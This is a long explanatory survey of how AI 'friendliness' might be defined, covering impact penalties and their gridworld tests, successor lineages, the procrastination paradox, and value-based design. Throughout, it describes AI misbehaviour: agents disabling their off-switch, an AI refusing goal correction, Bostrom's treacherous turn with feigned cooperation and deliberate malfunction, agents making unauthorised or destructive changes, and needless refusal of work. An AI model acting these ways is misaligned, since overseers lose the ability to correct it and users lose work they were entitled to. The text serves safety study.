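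Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. It is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, if the agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the agent is not penalized for the damage, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing. Both groups deal with this by comparing simulations of the future after the action and after doing nothing. Even then, the agent is not penalized for anything that would also have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment means a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee over the seats.

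### The experiments

Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, simple computer environments in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues used five, each with a side effect that the agent's reward didn't include. The agent could permanently push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

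| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

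The version of AUP that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its environment and looked nine steps ahead. Another version, which learned by trial and error without such a model, failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues put relative reachability at a disadvantage by running it with the inaction baseline. They expected it to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses.

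Krakovna and colleagues tested each measure of change with each baseline and averaged the results over 20 runs. Relative reachability and AUP's measure both interfered with the sushi under the starting-state baseline and performed well under the stepwise one. The two groups' off-switch results conflict. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, every penalty with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, but in the other group's test, AUP with that baseline disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues had no off-switch results of their own for the stepwise baseline.

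The experiments are good evidence that the choice of baseline matters, since changing only the baseline changed the behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that an impact measure would restrain a powerful system. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in a tiny world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that existing measures require the states to be observable, and no advanced agent can observe the whole of an open-ended environment.

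Later researchers have adapted these measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline in agents meant to act altruistically, but penalises only changes for the worse. This leaves the agent freer to improve things, though in Turner and colleagues' tests the same choice led an agent to disable its off-switch. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend AUP to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. Their method adjusts the penalty's strength as the agent works to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen target, which is a weaker guarantee than never causing one.

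Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only the result would have missed these changes. Unclear instructions explain only part of the problem, because the rate still averaged 8.4% on tasks with unambiguous instructions. Some side effects are also permanent, as when GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine during a cloud-computing task in *TheMCPCompany* (2025).

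*Task Success Is Not Enough* defines damage by setting a boundary of authorised changes for its tasks. An office is much simpler than the world Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind, so an explicit boundary may be more practical there than a general measure of impact.

### The machine that does nothing

A machine that never acts cannot break into a computer or knock over a vase, and its penalty under AUP is exactly zero, so it trivially passes the avoidance criterion. Experiments by Turner and colleagues came close to producing such a machine. When they set λ above 1, the agent never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the run and with it any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals, so the penalty outweighed the reward.

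A defender of this view can accept that an inert machine counts as friendly, since it is not ruinous to humanity, and treat usefulness as a separate requirement. But the defender then has to explain how the two requirements combine, and designers disagree about which comes first. Bajgar and Horenovsky let nothing overrule the safety filter. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method that puts the assigned task first, and the agent reduces side effects only as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of performance.

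Another reply is that the designers can tune the penalty, starting with a μ or λ so large that the machine does nothing and lowering it until the machine starts to be useful. Turner and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this. Armstrong and Levinstein are not, since a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might take the machine straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. There may not even be a safe setting in between, because news that the AI had done anything at all could influence economic policy or the development of AI, and the AI might foresee this.

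They suggest exempting the effect people want. If the AI's job is to send a message, its designers can leave the message's contents out of R and penalise everything else. This stops the AI from acting through other channels, but it doesn't make the message safe.

### When doing nothing is harmful

Stopping work may be the worst thing a driver on a winding road or a nurse in the middle of an operation can do. Impact measures tend to treat inaction as harmless because they use it as a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that researchers on side effects use this baseline as a reference point for measuring change, not as a standard of good performance. If the world is heading for a disaster, a low-impact machine won't prevent it.

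Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that an asteroid is approaching and people ask an AI to aim the laser that could deflect it. Saving the Earth would be an enormous impact, so a low-impact AI would refuse. Their solution uses two AIs. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one, and each tries to limit its impact only in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser would miss without the second coordinate, so each AI can give a correct answer and still count as low-impact. People then combine the two answers, and the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs can observe each other, because each would have to act on an assumption it can see is false. It also works only for a rescue that people have planned in advance.

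For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but they admit that it is hard to define one that suits every task. A list of harms can handle omissions more easily, because its author can forbid particular ones. "Eventually answers every emergency call" is a liveness property, but "never leaves an emergency call unanswered for more than a minute" is a safety property, because a machine that does nothing violates it as soon as the minute is up. With enough such deadlines, an avoidance criterion could require a machine to do a great deal of good. Its supporters would then have to agree on which services a machine owes to whom, which they had hoped to avoid.

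Current agents sometimes do nothing when they should act. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, counts excessive refusal as a failure. In one set-up, GPT-5.4 treated a routine warning that authentication was switched off as an order to stop and refused to continue in 39 runs. In another set-up, it received the same warning and continued. A refusal like this does little harm in a simulated office but could do far more in a hospital.

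### Helpers that the penalty does not count

AUP's penalty depends on what the agent itself could achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out that AUP and similar methods protect the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people around it. Basing the penalty on the agent's own abilities also causes problems when the agent builds another agent.

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, argues that such helpers, or subagents, can undermine AUP and other impact penalties. Suppose A builds B, and B changes the world a great deal. A's own ability to pursue its auxiliary goals may be about the same as if it had done nothing, so its penalty may be small even though B's changes would not have happened without A. The definition is flawed because it equates A's impact with a change in A's own abilities, when a system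 can also have a large effect on the world through another system's abilities.

One response is to measure changes in the world, whoever makes them. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure compares the world with the AI and the world without it, so it includes a helper's effects as far as the AI can predict them. With successors, they worry instead that the AI calculates R for itself, and a changed version of it might calculate R differently. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future copies were too. Several low-impact AIs could also have a large impact together. Making each AI indifferent to the others would deal with this, but Armstrong and Levinstein regard that as a patch.

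Another option is to count A and B as one system, as Critch and Krueger's broad definition allows. Someone then has to decide when a program that A wrote, trained or merely advised has become part of A.

A third option is to add a separate rule about helpers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five values for an agent, including low impact, which is measured by an extension of AUP. It also requires any subagents or successors the agent builds to respect commands to shut down. A list of harms could include a similar rule that a friendly system never builds a system that does anything on the list. If building such a system is itself on the list, the rule applies to B's helpers as well as A's, and to every later system in the lineage.

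## Friendly because it builds only friendly successors

Under the successor criterion, an AI system is friendly only if the systems it builds are friendly too, however well it behaves. A list of forbidden harms can also include building a system that commits any of them, but only as one item among others.

Critch and Krueger raise the question that motivates this criterion in a footnote. If system A builds system B, and B makes the Earth unsurvivable, did A bring that about? They leave the question open, but point out that any scientific claim that a system will not bring about such conditions is meaningless without an answer. If the answer is no, A's developer could correctly certify A as harmless even if B will go on to kill everyone.

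If an AI system is friendly only when its successors are, judging the system means judging them too. Ramana Kumar told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, that an AI agent that improves itself can be thought of as a parent agent turning into a child agent. The parent's total effects then include whatever its descendants do. To know that the parent is safe, one would have to understand every child that might come from it.

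Hardly anyone would say that a murderer's grandmother killed somebody, but most would hold the author of a computer worm responsible for machines that the worm's copies damaged. An AI system that designs a successor seems closer to the worm's author than to the grandmother, who didn't decide what her grandchild would be like. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the initial agent gets to decide exactly what the successor looks like.

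### A first system that writes the next one

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described a plan for a seed AI, a first system meant to improve or replace itself. Its starting program, the "initial dynamic", would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. The program's task, in its most general form, was to "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run".

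That code might be a better version of the same program, a legislative procedure or a constitution. It might not be a Friendly AI of any kind. If people turned out not to want their extrapolated wishes carried out at all, the system would replace itself with something they did want or shut itself down.

Most of the seed AI's value therefore lies in what it produces. Yudkowsky thought the programmers did not need to get the first version exactly right, because a satisfactory version could work out a better one. But he also wanted it to avoid any step that its successors could not undo. Suppose the programmers built a system that granted each person's individual wishes. They would have to write rules for how one person's wishes affect another's, and no later version could rewrite those rules, so any mistake would be permanent. A system that began from the wishes humanity has in common could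 still switch to individual wishes later.

### Heritable purpose

Critch and Krueger treat the same concern as an engineering problem. They call B a descendant of A if A's actions create B, and B's descendants also count as A's. A has a *heritable purpose* to the extent that its own actions directly benefit some objective and its descendants' collective actions also benefit it. They are most interested in the objective of human survival.

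They compare this to a corporation that creates only subsidiaries that serve its original purpose. If a subsidiary later turns against that purpose, or founds another company that does, the purpose was not perfectly heritable. By the same reasoning, if people built an AI system that drove humanity extinct, one could say that human survival had not been a heritable purpose of human civilisation.

A system can do no direct harm and still lack human survival as a heritable purpose. Critch and Krueger give the example of an automated training system that people use to develop other AI systems. If somebody can use it to develop an unsurvivable AI, it lacks that purpose, even if it only trains what it receives.

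Heritable purpose is less strict than the successor criterion, which A fails if even one successor is unfriendly. Heritable purpose comes in degrees and depends on what A's descendants do collectively, so A could still largely meet it if one descendant went wrong and the others contained the damage. It also avoids the circularity of defining "friendly" in terms of friendly successors, because human survival can be explained without mentioning descendants.

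### A definition that contains its own word

A definition can contain the word it defines and still work. A breed society might count a dog as purebred if and only if both its parents are purebred. This rule gives clear answers because the society registered a first group of dogs without asking about their parents, and every pedigree leads back to that group. The successor criterion instead makes a system's status depend on the systems that come after it, and a lineage of AI systems might have no last member whose status could settle the others'.

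In its simplest form, the criterion is:

*A system is friendly if and only if all its successors are friendly.*

Suppose A builds B, B builds C, and C builds nothing. C passes automatically because it has no successors that could be unfriendly. B passes because its only successor is C, and A then passes for the same reason. None of this depends on how the three systems otherwise behave, so C could release a lethal virus and still count as friendly. The criterion was introduced on the assumption that ruinous conduct would make C unfriendly, but its simple wording does not include that condition.

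Now suppose the lineage never ends, so S₁ builds S₂, S₂ builds S₃, and so on. Calling every system friendly is consistent with the definition, because each then has only friendly successors. Calling every system unfriendly is also consistent, because each then has an unfriendly successor. Both ways of labeling the systems are *solutions* of the definition.

There are no other solutions. If one member of the lineage is friendly, every member after it must be friendly. The member just before it then has only friendly successors, so it is friendly too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier member back to S₁. One friendly member therefore makes the whole lineage friendly, but the definition gives no reason to think there is one.

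Yudkowsky warned against this kind of circle in his 2004 plan, using a nonsense word: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." Answering that question already requires a definition of "flongy". But one can ask what definition of wisdom people would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then ask those wiser people the same question, and repeat this until the answer stops changing. The process starts with people as they are now, just as the breed society starts with its first dogs.

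The recursive definitions discussed here can have several solutions, but they always have a widest and a narrowest one. The widest solution includes every system that is friendly under at least one solution, and the narrowest includes only the systems that are friendly under all of them. In the endless lineage above, the widest solution includes every system and the narrowest includes none.

### Adding the system's own conduct

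An obvious repair is to require good behaviour as well:

*A system is friendly if and only if its own conduct is acceptable and all its successors are friendly.*

C is now friendly only if it behaves acceptably. B is friendly only if B and C both behave acceptably, and A only if all three do. If C releases the virus, all three are unfriendly, which is the verdict supporters of the criterion want. If a lineage ends, there is exactly one consistent way to classify its systems as friendly or unfriendly.

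An endless lineage whose members all behave acceptably still has two solutions, since "all are friendly" and "none are friendly" both fit. If one member misbehaves, say S₅, S₁ to S₅ are unfriendly in every solution. If S₆ and its successors all behave acceptably, the verdicts on them remain open.

Under the widest solution, a system is friendly exactly when it and every later member of its lineage behave acceptably. If S₁ is friendly, its own conduct is acceptable and S₂ is friendly, so S₂'s conduct is acceptable and S₃ is friendly, and so on along the lineage.

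That description doesn't contain the word "friendly", so we no longer need the recursion. But we do need an account of acceptable conduct, which the successor criterion doesn't provide. We have to take one from another view, for example by counting conduct as acceptable if its expected effects are good or if it includes none of the harms on a list. The successor criterion then extends that view to the whole lineage rather than competing with it. This can change the verdict, since A fails because of C's virus even if A's own record is perfect.

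We can build the narrowest solution in stages. We start a list with every system that behaves acceptably and has no successors. We then repeatedly add each well-behaved system whose successors are all on the list already. In an endless lineage, no system can be added first, because each has a successor that must already be on the list. The narrowest solution therefore includes a system only if its lineage ends and every member of that lineage behaves acceptably.

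The narrowest solution to this definition requires a system's lineage of successors to end eventually, and it is hard to see why friendliness should require that. A system that looked after people well and kept updating itself forever would fail, because each update counts as a successor, while one that did exactly the same but switched itself off after a million years would pass. If acceptable conduct is a safety property, so is the widest solution, since one bad act by any member of the lineage violates it. The narrowest solution's requirement that the lineage end is a liveness property. The widest solution is the sensible choice for a rule about what systems must not do.

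### Requiring a good deed

A lineage in which everyone behaves acceptably may never do anyone any good. Suppose we want a cure for some disease. We might not care which system finds it, because a machine that builds the machine that finds the cure has done its part. This suggests a different definition:

*A system is friendly if and only if it does the good deed or builds a friendly successor.*

In the finite lineage, C has no successor, so it passes only if it finds the cure itself. B passes if B or C finds it, and A passes if any of the three does. This seems reasonable, but A could behave terribly and still pass because C found the cure, so the definition would need to be combined with a rule about conduct.

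The definition can go badly wrong in an endless lineage, because it can count every member as friendly even if nobody ever finds the cure or looks for it. Each member would qualify by building a successor that also counts as friendly. The widest solution therefore allows endless deferral. Under the narrowest solution, a system is friendly only if it or some later member of the lineage finds the cure.

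| A system is friendly if and only if … | Lineage A, B, C | Endless lineage, widest solution | Endless lineage, narrowest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its successors are friendly | all pass, whatever they do | all pass, whatever they do | none passes |
| its own conduct is acceptable and all its successors are friendly | a system passes if it and all later members behave acceptably | a system passes if it and all later members behave acceptably | none passes |
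| it does the good deed or builds a friendly successor | a system passes if it or a later member does the deed | all pass, even if nobody does the deed | a system passes if it or a later member does the deed |

The widest solution is therefore the right one for a prohibition, and the narrowest is right for a requirement to do something. Someone who wants both a prohibition and a requirement can avoid choosing between the solutions by dropping the recursion and saying that every system in the lineage must behave acceptably and at least one must do the good deed.

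### The procrastination paradox

An AI system that reasons about its own successors can make a mistake that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a button does a great deal of good if anyone presses it, no matter when. Each agent in an endless lineage can press the button or leave it to a successor that reasons in the same way, and presses it unless it is certain that a later agent will. If every agent is certain of this, no agent ever presses the button.

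S₁ considers what S₂ will do. Either S₂ will press the button, or S₂ will be certain that a later agent will press it. S₁ trusts S₂'s reasoning, so in both cases it concludes that a later agent will press the button, and it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way about its own successor, so no agent presses the button.

The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces the problem using probabilities. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. Let pᵢ be the oracle's probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i must press if pᵢ₊₁ is less than 1 and may do anything if pᵢ₊₁ equals 1.

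Suppose pᵢ were less than 1 for some agent i. Then pᵢ₊₁ would also be less than 1, since any press by a later agent counts towards both. Agent i would then have to press, which would make pᵢ equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so every pᵢ must be 1. Every agent is then free to do nothing, and the oracle can consistently report that the button is certain to get pressed and that no particular agent ever presses it.

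A reader of the post pointed out that the argument relies on induction without a base case. It passes the task from each agent to the next without showing that the chain ever ends. One remedy is to give the first agent a counter set to 10, require each successor to have a lower number, and require an agent at zero to press the button. Some agent would then press it after at most ten handovers. Some agent would also have to press it if the universe could hold only finitely many agents.

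The countdown has to use ordinary numbers. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses an endless decreasing series of numbers. Ordinary whole numbers cannot form such a series, because any countdown from one of them reaches zero. But "nonstandard" versions of arithmetic contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary whole number, and a countdown from one of these can go on forever.

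A theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong supports the same conclusion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, describes an infinite series of theories that each include ordinary arithmetic and prove that the next theory is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. The theorem shows that such theories can be true only of number systems that contain nonstandard numbers, which are extra numbers beyond the ordinary ones. Each theory could contain the claim that the button gets pressed at some step n, but n might be one of the extra numbers, a step that no agent ever reaches.

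Making the agents less trusting causes a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that naive approaches in their model either let an agent put off an important task forever or prevented it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself. The second failure comes from Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

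### Whether endless deferral matters

Some readers of the post on reflective oracles doubted that any of this matters. One asked whether infinite buck-passing could happen in real life, and had trouble taking the paradox seriously because so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems. Another gave the best answer they had, which was that even in the infinite case, a person immediately sees that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal method that misses this fails to capture something about human reasoning, so one might hesitate to rely on it elsewhere.

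The paradox also depends on delay having no downside. Suppose a cure is worth 100 points today and loses 1% of its value with each handover. Pressing the button now gains 100 points and leaving it to the next agent gains at most 99, so S₁ has a reason to press. A small risk of failure has the same effect. If each handover has a one in a thousand chance of losing the task, S₁ can't be certain that a later agent will press the button, so it no longer has an excuse to wait.

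Participants in the discussion thought that discounting later results would probably allow a proof that the agents act well. But one of them asked whether there is any length of time after which it would be almost as good for a wonderful civilisation to die as to last forever, and anyone who discounts the future steadily has to say yes.

Deferral can be harmful even without an infinite line of separate machines, because a single agent's future selves can play the part of successors. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that looks after a reservoir. At each step it can tap the whole reservoir or make a sacrifice to maintain it for another step. An agent that in effect believes it has unlimited time always chooses maintenance, so it keeps making sacrifices and nobody ever drinks the water.

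An AI system asked to cure a disease might similarly keep building a better researcher instead of looking for the cure itself. Each step could be sensible on its own, since a better researcher would find the cure sooner. Even the narrowest solution would allow a line of successors to do this for ten thousand years before finding the cure, because it requires the task to be done but sets no deadline. Adding one solves this, as in the earlier example of emergency calls.

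### What counts as building a successor

All the definitions so far assume that we can tell which systems A has built. Critch and Krueger distinguish creating a system intentionally, subserviently and accidentally. A creates B intentionally if A's own planning selects actions because they will produce B. It does so subserviently if a person or another AI uses A as a tool to make B. It does so accidentally if no one intends to create B. For example, an AI that searches through possible programs without constraints might write a dangerous one because it came up in the search.

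Copies are the easiest case, but even here it can be unclear whether A running on a thousand computers is one system or a thousand. If the copy on the second computer does something terrible, that may be A's own conduct or a successor's. Someone who judges only A's own conduct has to decide which, but someone who requires acceptable conduct throughout the lineage doesn't, because A fails either way.

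Learning makes it harder to distinguish a system from its successor. *Embedded Agency* lists making tools, making successors, and learning and growing as ways for an agent to improve, and treats trusting one's future self as the same kind of problem as trusting a successor. To an agent that is part of the world it acts in, its future self is another part of the environment. If so, a system that learns from every conversation has a new successor after each one, and the lineage A, B, C might describe a single machine over one afternoon.

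The connection is much looser when one system shapes another through training data. Suppose A writes a million worked solutions to mathematics problems, and another company later trains B on them and a great deal of other text. A has shaped B, perhaps substantially, even though A had no information about B. If A's text is on the public internet, it may have slightly shaped thousands of systems. Counting them all as successors would make nearly every widely used system responsible for every later one, so a single disaster would make almost all of the industry's systems count as unfriendly.

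Advice to human engineers is harder still to classify. Suppose engineers' design for a new model works well only after a programming assistant suggests a change. The new model may then be a successor of the assistant. Asking whether the model would have turned out differently without the assistant's help is not a reliable test. A different assistant might have made the same suggestion a day later, and the test would then count the first assistant as contributing nothing, even though the engineers used its suggestion. The test also includes far too much, since the model would have turned out differently without the electricity company.

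Critch and Krueger deliberately leave open exactly what counts as creating a descendant. They say the right notion is whichever one best guides efforts to reduce existential risk, and that safety methods that work for a broad notion will cover more cases. This is good advice for designing precautions, but it works less well for sorting systems into friendly and unfriendly, because a broad notion also makes more ancestors count as unfriendly.

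Critch and Krueger also consider avoiding the problem by designing AI systems that never create descendants. Such a system would only have to behave acceptably itself. But its designers would especially need a precise definition of "creating a descendant", since the system must recognise what to avoid. Most mathematical models of AI assume a clean boundary between an agent and its surroundings, which real machines don't have. Relying on people to recognise a descendant might not work either, because a capable system could find ways to copy itself or engineer new systems that nobody would identify as descendants.

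### Honest mistakes

Suppose A designs B carefully, tests it thoroughly and has every reason to think it safe. B then does something ruinous because of a fault nobody could have detected. Under a strict reading of the successor criterion, A was unfriendly all along.

The strict reading has some merit, since A's good intentions don't help B's victims. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that honest goodness does not guarantee a good outcome "if vision fails". He criticized people who admit they might be wrong and then carry on as planned, and thought they should instead prepare safeguards and ways to recover.

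But the strict reading has the same problem as judging the coin-flipping AI by how the coin lands. Two identical copies of A could take the same care and build successors with the same flaw, yet receive opposite verdicts because only one successor met the conditions that exposed it. It seems better to judge A by how likely its way of building is to produce something unfriendly. An unforeseeable failure would then count only a little against A, while a habit of skipping tests would count heavily even if every successor so far had turned out well.

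Any limit on the chance of a mistake must account for the length of the lineage. Suppose each handover has an independent 1% chance of producing an unfriendly successor. The chance that ten handovers all go well is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For a hundred handovers it is about 37%, and it approaches zero as the lineage continues. If instead each generation is twice as careful as the last, so that the risk falls from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total risk stays below 2% even in an endless lineage. A careful system may therefore not be good enough unless it also builds successors that are better than it is at building successors.

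Yudkowsky proposed a rule that people should not trust anything until they have seen that it works better than they do. Under this rule, nobody should set a self-replacing AI irrevocably in motion until it is significantly better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

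An AI system A might mistake an improvement in its successors for a disaster. Yudkowsky imagined showing the United States of 2000 to Americans of 1800. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. If A would be horrified by what its distant successors do, either A or its successors may be at fault. We can't use the successor criterion to determine which without a standard of friendliness that doesn't depend on what A would approve of.

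He guessed that the seed AI's successor would contain a bill of rights, and that it might impose those rights on every later system forever, even if people changed their minds. But he refused to write the rights into the seed AI himself, because he expected that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong.

### Lineages that approve of themselves

One way to keep goals stable across a lineage of AI systems is to have each system approve only successors that share its goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called this "tiling" because the same pattern repeats, as on a tiled floor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results about when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

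A lineage that tiles perfectly may still be a disaster. If the first system wants to turn everything into paperclips, it will approve a successor that wants the same, and that successor will approve the next. Each would count the others as friendly by its own standards. The simplest form of the successor criterion has the same difficulty, because the members of a lineage can agree completely whether they are good or bad.

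Stuart Armstrong develops the point in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. He noticed that several worries about AI have the same structure, including AI systems that build dangerously different successors, systems that hack their own rewards, and attempts to extrapolate human values that arrive at nasty ones. In each case, a process changes a set of values until no further change is needed, judged only by the values it has reached. People's original moral intuitions go in at the beginning but play no part in the test for stopping.

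We can therefore conclude only that a process that reaches such a point is stable. Armstrong adds that there are many stable points rather than one or a few. Yudkowsky also allowed in 2004 that different starting programs might lead to different self-consistent results, but this did not much worry him as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

Armstrong is more worried, because he thinks errors push the process towards the wrong stable points. For example, someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom needs many steps to work out a difficult balance. Later steps have a chance to correct an error as long as the conflict between the two values remains. But if the person drops one of the values at any step, the conflict disappears, the process ends, and nothing remains to bring the lost value back. A long lineage offers many opportunities for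 this kind of error, and an early one can greatly change where the lineage ends up.

He groups the possible remedies into four classes:

- reduce or prevent errors along the way, for instance by solving the tiling problem;
- solve all or most of the problem in advance by specifying the right values;
- stay close to the starting point, for instance with low-impact AI or systems that serve only as tools;
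- work out what bad stable points have in common, and avoid them.

Reducing errors preserves whatever values the first system has, so it helps only if those values are good. Specifying the right values in advance would solve this, but it requires a complete account of human values, which nobody has. Keeping successors close to the first system doesn't require such an account, but it limits what the lineage can achieve, and someone still has to measure how far the successors have moved from it.

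Looking for signs that a stable point is bad seems more modest, and readers of the post discussed using a loss of moral complexity as one such sign. If values usually go wrong by becoming too simple, a rule could forbid an agent from resolving a conflict in a way that makes its morality less complex. Armstrong replied that he had suggested something similar, requiring values to be about as complex as human ones. Another reader objected that someone who applies different moral rules to people of different races and then adopts a single set for everyone has made their morality simpler, which few would call a loss. A loss of complexity might still serve as a warning sign, but a system that was forbidden to simplify its morality would refuse some moral progress.

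Other readers questioned whether stability is worth wanting. One suggested that a thriving society may never have a set of values that is both nice and stable, so people should learn to live with some inconsistency. Another proposed choosing a good process of change rather than a good final state, since human values have kept changing along with societies. But someone replied that an inconsistent morality is unstable in a system that can improve itself, so if people leave conflicts unresolved, a later version of the system may resolve them badly.

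Values can also disappear without any inconsistency or error. One reader observed that most Westerners no longer put much weight on honouring their ancestors, although doing so is roughly consistent with their other values. It takes time and resources, and the dead can't object to being neglected. A lineage of AI systems might neglect some human interest for the same reason, with each system giving it slightly less attention than the one before and still approving of its successor.

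## Friendly because of its values and design

On the inspection view, whether an AI system is friendly depends on why it acts, and its good effects, restraint and good successors are at most signs of friendliness. For example, two nurses might each work on a ward for ten years without harming a patient, one because she cares about the patients and the other because the ward has cameras. Their records are identical, but most people would prefer to have the first nurse on duty if the cameras failed.

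Knowing why a system has avoided harm helps predict what it will do with more power or less supervision, because its reasons can also apply in situations its record doesn't cover. Good effects, restraint and good successors can also have causes other than friendliness. The coin-flipping AI does good by luck, a system may be harmless only because it has had no opportunity to do harm, and a careless system may happen to build a good successor.

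A supporter of this view might claim that being friendly means having good values, or only that values are the best guide to what a system will do. Taken strictly, the first claim implies that a well-meaning machine is friendly even if it poisons a town's water out of ignorance. Requiring good design as well helps, because a well-designed machine would check its facts before acting.

Yudkowsky wrote the classic case for looking at a system's design, but he cared about internal workings only because they produce external results. He considered a machine that chooses whichever option comes first in alphabetical order. If this somehow produced friendly behaviour, and kept doing so while the machine modified itself, he would have called it "an excellent and entirely acceptable decision system".

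### Why structure matters more than content

Yudkowsky divided building a Friendly AI into three problems. Content is getting a particular decision right, acquisition is making a system that can learn what is friendly, and structure is making a system that wants to learn it. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, because any AI project has to give its system knowledge and a way to acquire more.

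He starts from the near certainty that the programmers will make mistakes. A mistake in the content of the system's goals is a fairly small risk if the system aims to find and correct such errors, but otherwise it may be permanent.

Suppose an AI has three goals and treats them as correct by definition. Its programmers realise that the third was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue only two of its current goals if it allows the change, and all three if it refuses. It therefore refuses, even if it has no malice or instinct for self-preservation.

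Intermediate goals don't cause this problem. An AI that plans to take a certain road to the airport has no reason to defend the plan once it learns that the road is closed. Yudkowsky wanted a system to treat its highest goals similarly, as uncertain hypotheses about what is friendly. The system would then treat a programmer's correction as evidence about what is friendly.

He illustrated this with four imaginary AIs that share a misunderstanding and differ only in the structure around it. Each is told "Love thy mommy and daddy" and takes this to mean filling the universe with copies of its programmer. The first rejects the programmer's correction because changing its goal would mean fewer copies. The second also has the goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it decides to rewire his brain. The third accepts the correction but has already transformed the American Midwest.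 The fourth is unsure of its goal and has learned that a ten-second delay does little harm, so it asks the programmer first.

Structure alone isn't enough, however. Yudkowsky thought a system would need some correct content to find the rest. He also warned that attaching a number to a goal and calling it a probability doesn't make the system uncertain in the right way. If some signal can raise or lower the number, the system may pursue the signal instead.

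### The treacherous turn

A system with bad aims may also have good reasons to behave well for a while. The philosopher Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls what happens next the treacherous turn. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system has a final aim that conflicts with what people want.
2. It foresees that if it acts on this aim while it is weak, people will shut it down or change it.
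3. It can achieve more of its aim by waiting, so it cooperates, and it gets better at cooperating as it becomes more capable.
4. A system with good aims would also cooperate at this stage, so the two have equally clean records.
5. Once nobody can stop the system with bad aims, it has no more reason to wait.

The post *Treacherous Turn* distinguishes two abilities that matter in the last step. A system may become able to take what it wants by force, which removes its reason to trade and cooperate. It may also become able to resist being shut down or altered, which removes its reason to appear friendly.

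Bostrom imagines an AI turning on people after years of reassuring evidence. Driverless vehicles crash less often as their software improves, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment and let it out because it performs superbly. The trend was real, but all the evidence for it came from systems too weak to gain anything by turning on people.

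The system doesn't have to want to survive. Bostrom suggests that it might let its makers terminate it if it expects them to give the next system similar goals. It might even malfunction deliberately to lead them to a false but comforting theory, so that they trust their next design more.

He also describes a turn that begins without any deception. An AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it can do so only by giving useful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. This case is a problem for the inspection view too, because an inspector who read the goal correctly in the early years would have found nothing alarming in it. To see the danger, the inspector would also have had to work out how the AI would pursue the goal once it had options it didn't yet have.

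The argument shows that a system with bad aims can have a spotless record, but not how often this happens. A system with bad aims would reveal them early if it had poor foresight, and even one with good foresight might be bad at pretending. Anyone who wants to know whether the system they built has bad aims has a reason to examine its internals.

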